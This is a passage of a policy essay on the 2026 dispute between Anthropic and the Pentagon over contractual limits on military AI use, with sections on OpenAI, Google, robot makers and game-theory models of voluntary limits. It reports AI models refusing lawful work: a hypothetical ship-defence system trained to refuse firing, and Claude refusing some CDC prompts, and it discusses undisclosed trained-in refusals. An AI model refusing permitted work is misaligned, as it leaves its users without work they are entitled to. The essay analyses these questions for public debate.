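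The company argues that a contract can protect people's rights until the law catches up with the technology. That is reasonable, but the limit on surveillance protects only Americans.

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic control of the military. AFPI, a think tank that supports the administration, argued in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct war. It added that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

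Suppose dozens of drones attack a warship and its defences have to fire faster than the crew can approve each shot. The law would allow them to fire without that approval. But if the software had learned in training to avoid autonomous killing, it might refuse, and the crew would have no time to get it to fire. In a milder case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude (not Claude Gov) refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nobody had meant to obstruct its work, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

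Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If his account is accurate, it is the best evidence for the Pentagon's position, because commanders cannot wait for a company to answer a call.

Tests can find some refusals in advance, but not all. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large language model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to keep Claude out of a ship's defences, and perhaps to end the contract, but it does not justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

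### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It named three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The first two sound like Anthropic's, but the contract lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. In the wording OpenAI first published, the limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so this limit is much weaker than a fixed ban. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

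OpenAI also said that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI. On paper, the arrangement gives OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, but weaker contractual limits.

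That control could become a legal problem. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation under Section 4713, a safeguard that blocks a lawful request might count too. OpenAI is safe from this legal risk as long as the Pentagon is satisfied with the arrangement.

There is no public evidence that either company's models have been used in the two ways Anthropic refused, but the broader work moved to a rival. The dispute also led to new public rules in Trump's June memorandum, which limit suppliers and favour the customer.

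### Google and employee protest

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, asking it to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas.

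The protest changed Google's policy for almost seven years, but it did not stop Maven. The protest may have had some influence on public rules. Later in 2018, the Pentagon asked an advisory board to draft ethical principles for AI, which it adopted in 2020. The principles require human responsibility and a way to switch systems off, but they do not rule out the kind of work Google gave up.

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its executives said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies should help support national security. That July the Pentagon awarded Google an agreement the same size as Anthropic's, and in December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

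Employee protests have had less success since 2018. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. The Maven contract had been small by Google's standards, so the company lost little by giving it up to satisfy AI researchers, who were scarce. Military work is now worth far more, and what happened to Anthropic is a warning to other companies that might refuse it.

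OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both cases. In the Californian case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers openly. Lin cited their brief as evidence that the punishment chilled debate, so the brief had a modest effect on the ruling.

### The robot makers' pledge

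In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also said they would look into customers' intentions when possible. They did not object to the weapons that states already use to defend themselves.

Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, had already shown a robot dog carrying a rifle at a trade fair in 2021. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers took rifle-carrying robot dogs to an exercise in Cambodia, and some of them looked like Unitree's models. Unitree has said it does not sell to the military. If the robots were its products, they probably reached the army through a reseller, and a manufacturer's promise does little to prevent such resales.

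In 2023, Boston Dynamics backed a Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots, but the bill exempted the military. No government punished the companies for their pledge, probably because no army depended on them for armed robots.

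## Should developers do more than governments require?

Developers have good reason to test their models, disclose what they find and advise governments, even when no law requires it. These steps give other people more information without taking any decisions away from them. It is much harder to justify letting a company control how an elected government lawfully uses a model. Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about that control, which can make the case for voluntary testing, disclosure and advice look weaker than it is.

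There are five separate arguments for a direct role, and they don't all support the same actions.

### Developers know their systems best

This argument assumes that a company knows more than anyone outside it about how its model behaves and fails, and that decisions about a dangerous technology go better when people who understand it take part. Boulanin and colleagues report that large companies typically go further and claim to be best placed to develop safety protocols, and that they fear heavy-handed regulation would stifle innovation.

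But these companies profit from the products they judge. The release of ChatGPT reportedly led Google and Anthropic to ship their own models faster, according to Boulanin and colleagues, and many people who worked on safety at OpenAI left because they disagreed with how much care the company took. Companies also influence which dangers get attention. Charles Ovink of UNODA argues in an essay for ORF, an Indian think tank, that the way the industry talks about AI shapes the whole debate on risk. He thought prominent warnings focused on hypothetical superhuman systems when people could already misuse existing ones. Such systems look less hypothetical now, but his point about the industry's influence on the debate still holds.

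A developer has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own model, so its claims are more credible when they could cost it sales. Saying that the model can't do a job a customer wants to pay for is more credible than saying that it is safe enough to sell. For example, Amodei called current systems too unreliable for robotic weapons, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An independent tester should still check such claims, because a reputation for caution can attract customers.

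The argument therefore supports a duty for developers to share what they know more than it supports a right for them to decide. Developers also lack some relevant knowledge, such as what soldiers would have to use without the model.

### Developers can act before release

*Emerging AI governance for international security* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) explains this argument with a dilemma that the academic David Collingridge described about forty years earlier. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, change is slow and expensive. Developers are involved at the early stage, when legislators usually are not. Late changes are especially hard with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies after publication.

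The dilemma also applies to developers, who can't reliably foresee the harm either. And if the important choices come before release, a few firms in a few countries make them for everyone. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) concludes that AI development should arguably be under democratic control because AI affects everyone. Boulanin and colleagues found that the largest companies preferred light national regulation to a UN process, while AI practitioners from countries that build little AI were more positive about an international regime.

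Companies' choices may also follow their home country's interests. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. Many Americans would call that responsible, but a customer in a third country might notice that its own access depends on how a foreign company views its politics.

Still, somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and releasing it without much thought affects just as many people. The objection is a reason for developers to consult more widely rather than do less. They could, for example, pay testers from countries where they have no offices.

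### Developers move faster than treaties

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade, and their new mandate runs to 2028, while a developer can change a filter in a day. In *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, Conn (2025) argues that governments can't keep up with AI, so for now developers and users are responsible for keeping it safe. Some evidence suggests that early action helps. AI did not seem to have a dramatic effect on the 2024 elections, and Boulanin and colleagues name preventive measures by industry and policymakers among the reasons.

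A company can drop a voluntary rule as quickly as it adopted it. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, says that seven leading companies promised the White House in 2023 to test powerful models before release, and that most had quietly retreated by 2025. He also quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who said the company had cut back its own safety framework because unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gantt expects Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to make costly limits even harder to keep.

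Government policy isn't much steadier than company policy. The Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety as soon as it took office. Statutes are harder to reverse than executive orders or company rules. A company can make its rules more durable by publishing them and promising notice before any change.

Adopting a rule quickly also achieves little if nobody follows it. Conn cites research that found people did not use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, when an organisation adopted it and did nothing else. She thinks training and active promotion can change that.

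### The law leaves gaps

Existing law doesn't cover every dangerous use of AI, and someone has to deal with those uses until it does. Amodei made this argument about surveillance. Gantt, a law student at Harvard, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but argues that the company shouldn't set them, because nobody elected its leaders, they have no constitutional mandate, and the public can't hold them to account for the terms they offer the Pentagon. He calls the arrangement "reverse regulation" because a private firm regulates its government customer.

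Gantt also thinks that private limits make legislation less likely. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect without a protest or a hearing. His model for lasting protection is the 1970s, when a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, the public reacted, and Congress passed a law in 1978 to limit surveillance.

The record partly supports Gantt. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's two limits for well over a year, and Congress did not write them into law. The conflict became public in February 2026, and by July a Senate panel had approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The dispute may not have caused this, but it would not have happened if Anthropic had had no limits to defend. Gantt's argument therefore works against limits applied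 quietly, but much less well against an open refusal.

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal distinguish three sources of influence. A company may have epistemic authority because people trust its knowledge, and market authority because of its economic power. Groups that work for widely shared moral goals can have moral authority. None of these authorises a company or group to make decisions on other people's behalf. Only voters, or a body they have empowered, can give that authorisation.

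States have sometimes delegated such power to a private organisation. Under the Geneva Conventions, for example, the Red Cross monitors how states carry out humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal doubt that companies will receive a comparable mandate, but they think companies can strengthen accountability and transparency, as long as their efforts are more than an attempt to win customers' trust.

One reply from defenders of Anthropic appeals to public opinion. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more oversight of AI, cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use as to say that the armed forces should use AI however they want. The poll shows that many Americans support such limits, but it doesn't give the public a way to remove a limit later, and it didn't include foreigners against whom the military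 might use AI.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, had asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. Wiblin's better reply is that people in a democracy are free to decline work they object to. He says Luckey confuses obeying a government with believing in democracy, since authoritarian states are the ones that don't let companies refuse their offers.

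This argument is convincing about a refusal to sell, but it does less to address Luckey's practical worry about what happens after the sale. Even a term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and a supplier that enforces the term gets a say in those decisions.

### Those who create a risk should reduce it

People hold a factory responsible for polluting a river whether or not a regulator has noticed. Similarly, a developer whose model makes an attack easier has some responsibility for that, even if the attacker has more. Stanley-Lockman points out that risk is spread over a technology's life, from design to use, so no organisation can manage it alone. A developer's duty is therefore limited to the risk its own model adds. That duty justifies safeguards, and sometimes a refusal, but it doesn't give a company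 authority over everything a customer does.

One objection is that a rival may supply what a company refuses to, so the company loses the contract and nobody is safer. One answer is that taking part in something wrong is still wrong when others are willing to do it. People who accept this will refuse even if it changes nothing. Everyone else needs to know how likely a rival is to take the contract, and what difference it would make if the rival did the work instead.

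### Why two firms both drop a limit

Suppose two firms sell similar models and each has a limit on military use. If both keep their limits, each gets 3. If only one drops its limit, that firm wins the contracts and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both drop their limits, they split the contracts and each gets 2. The numbers are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter. The table shows what one firm gets.

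| What the two firms do | No penalty | Penalty of 2 for dropping | Penalty of 2 for keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limit | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| This firm keeps it, the rival drops it | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| This firm drops it, the rival keeps it | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both drop it | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Without a penalty, each firm does better by dropping the limit, whether it expects its rival to keep it (4 instead of 3) or drop it (2 instead of 1). So both drop it and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 3. Neither firm has to be greedy or careless for this to happen. Kaplan's remark about competitors is a fair summary of the reasoning.

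A penalty of 2 for dropping the limit reverses the result. If the other firm keeps the limit, a firm now gets 2 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the other firm drops the limit, a firm gets 0 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. Both firms therefore keep the limit, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. It could come from a regulator's fine or from the loss of customers and staff, but a law is the most dependable source because it applies to both firms at once.

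If the government imposes a penalty of 2 for keeping the limit, a firm gains 3 rather than 1 by dropping it, whatever its rival does. If both firms keep the limit, each now gets only 1, less than the 2 each gets when both drop it, so they would no longer want an agreement to keep it, even if competition law allowed one. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was a penalty of this kind, and under the appeals court's ruling, good intentions don't protect a company from it.

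The example leaves out several things that could help a limit survive:

- Firms meet again. If the rival would respond by dropping the limit for good, a firm that drops it first gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. A patient firm would hold on, provided that each can see what the other is doing, which is difficult when the work is classified.
- A firm may gain from its reputation. Anthropic kept its limits when its rivals accepted looser terms, and its valuation still rose, though probably for other reasons.
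- The payoffs belong to the firms and not to the public. If the limit is a bad one, such as a refusal to help hospitals defend their networks, the public is better off when competition breaks it.

### What does a refusal change?

The effect of a refusal depends on the chance that someone else supplies the same thing (p), the delay before they do (D), and how much harm the substitute causes per month compared with the original (q). If the customer would otherwise have used the original for T months, then:

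share of harm avoided = 1 − p × q × (T − D) / T

The table uses invented values and a period of 24 months.

| Chance of replacement | Delay | Harm from the substitute | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 month | Same | 9% |
| 95% | 6 months | Same | 29% |
| 50% | 6 months | Same | 63% |
| 95% | 1 month | Half as much | 54% |
| 95% | 1 month | A fifth more | −9% |

The last two rows differ because a worse substitute can reduce harm or increase it. If a company refuses to provide mass surveillance and the replacement is bad at connecting people's records, fewer people lose their privacy. But more civilians may die if a company refuses to identify targets and the replacement is worse at telling a school from a barracks. Companies tend not to discuss this effect when they explain a refusal, though it can matter more than the delay.

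The chance that a rival will replace a company that refuses rises quickly with the number of rivals. If three rivals decide independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 94 per cent. If each has only a 20 per cent chance, the figure is still about 49 per cent. One company's refusal therefore has a small direct effect unless its rivals are also reluctant.

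Another developer was almost certain to replace Anthropic. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* reports that in the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum, xAI agreed to let the armed forces use its model in classified settings without restrictions. Google and OpenAI could also have replaced Anthropic.

The delay is harder to judge. Hegseth allowed at most six months for the changeover (Deseret News, 2026). In mid-June, less than four months after the break, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude (Fortune, 2026), though it had an interest in making the move look easy. Those figures cover work Claude was already doing, which could have continued with little interruption because Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the changeover. For the two refused uses, the delay was the time a rival needed to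 get its model running on classified networks, probably between a few weeks and several months.

With a substitute of similar quality, these values fall roughly between the first two rows of the table. That assumes the Pentagon wanted the refused uses, which it denies. If it didn't want them, the refusal prevented nothing directly.

The formula ignores indirect effects, which may well be larger. A public refusal can start a debate, lead to a law, or encourage employees elsewhere to object. It can also provoke rules that make the next refusal harder, such as Trump's June memorandum. A company that leaves also loses its chance to influence how the armed forces use AI. Conn thinks that developers who worry about military use should talk to military leaders instead of avoiding them, because armies will adapt civilian technology anyway and badly want technical advice.

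She also describes armed forces as among the most cautious adopters of new systems. She wrote this in November 2025. Two months later, the Pentagon told commanders that moving too slowly was the greater risk, which weakens this part of her case. The need for technical advice has probably grown.

### Four views of who should act

Boulanin and colleagues consider self-governance useful but insufficient, for much the same reason as in the two-firm example. They want common minimum standards, and they want governments to build their own expertise so that corporate interests don't steer policy. The weakness of this view is that a state that fears falling behind its rivals has the same reason to drop a rule as a firm does. The SIPRI study addresses part of this problem by listing steps that need no international agreement, such as public facilities where small companies can have their models tested.

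Others think that elected governments alone should decide how to use AI in war. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that radar, jet engines and GPS came from private industry without a corporate veto, and that contractors don't answer to voters. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the armed forces want to avoid restrictions fixed in advance because future combat is unpredictable. It adds that autonomous systems in Ukraine already hit targets at three to four times the usual rate.

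The comparison with radar is weakened by a difference in what the technologies can do: a language model can read a country's private messages, unlike a radar set. But the point about voters is sound. Open Forum's *Gods and demons* also accepts that a democratic state has a legitimacy that companies lack, though it defends the Pentagon's position only for specific uses and with current technology.

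Civil-liberties groups see legislators as mainly at fault. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed Judge Lin's ruling and noted that she had left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. He blames Congress for letting Americans' privacy depend on "the whims of private companies". The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends putting the missing rules in the defence bill for 2027.

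*Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes two reforms that apply to the two-firm example. New legal restrictions on what the armed forces may do would stop rivals from competing to supply technology for the banned uses. Stronger legal protection for suppliers would let a firm keep its limits on use without being penalized. Congress could pass the second reform even if it never agreed on the first.

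This view has more in common with the previous one than the tone of the debate suggests. The Washington Times article also says that the argument belongs partly in Congress. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether to trust the president and the Pentagon with the decision while Congress does nothing.

Fujimoto and Benz give researchers a leading role in studying arms control, but not in deciding what states may do. They point out that past agreements reduced catastrophic risks because both sides gained. They also acknowledge critics who think arms control can't change conflicting interests, or that it can even make war more likely by disturbing the balance of power.

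Their proposal raises few problems of legitimacy, since inventing a way to check an agreement doesn't commit any state to one. But both authors work at an American national laboratory, and a rival government might not trust a tool that came only from there.

### Which actions are easier to justify

Whether a case is easy or hard depends mostly on what the government can still do afterwards. The table lists the actions from easiest to hardest.

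| What the developer does | What the government can still do |
|---|---|
| Tests its model and discloses the failures | Everything it could do before, with better information |
| Advises on rules | Ignore the advice |
| Declines to sell | Buy from someone else |
| Sells under limits agreed in advance | Reject the contract, or plan around the limits |
| Trains the model to refuse lawful tasks without telling the customer | Find the refusals in tests, or during an operation |
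| Keeps the power to approve or stop individual operations | Ask the company |

Developers need no mandate to run tests or give advice, because neither binds anyone. They still have a conflict of interest, which is why Boulanin and colleagues ask companies to make it safer for outsiders to evaluate their models.

Declining to sell is ordinary commerce. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* says that companies choose what to sell, just as buyers choose what to buy. Amodei accepted the buyer's freedom when he called it the Pentagon's prerogative to choose its contractors, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). A company's freedom to decline is more troubling when it is the only supplier of something a country needs, which gives governments a good reason to keep several suppliers.

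Limits agreed in advance are a middle case. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular operation and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. If that is accurate, its two limits were more like a bridge's weight limit than a veto. The comparison fits autonomous weapons, where the company said its product wasn't good enough, better than surveillance, where it also disagreed with what the law allows.

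Hidden refusals and company control over live operations are the hardest developer restrictions to defend. Commanders can't plan around a refusal they don't know about, and a company executive far from the fighting has neither the information nor the authority to approve a strike. Even people who think companies should set firm limits have reason to want those limits written down and tested before anyone depends on the software.

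Two circumstances change this ranking. If a use is unlawful, a company that refuses it isn't overruling anyone's legitimate decision, and staff who help with it may be committing a crime. If a government is unelected, the argument about elected leaders doesn't apply, so a developer needs less justification for imposing limits on a dictatorship than on a democracy.

Developers can also protect human judgment without keeping any power for themselves. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm instead of following procedure. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI could allow that kind of disobedience. An engineer can help by designing the screen to show the software's confidence level and the evidence for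 its warning, and by letting an operator who doubts the warning stop the process.
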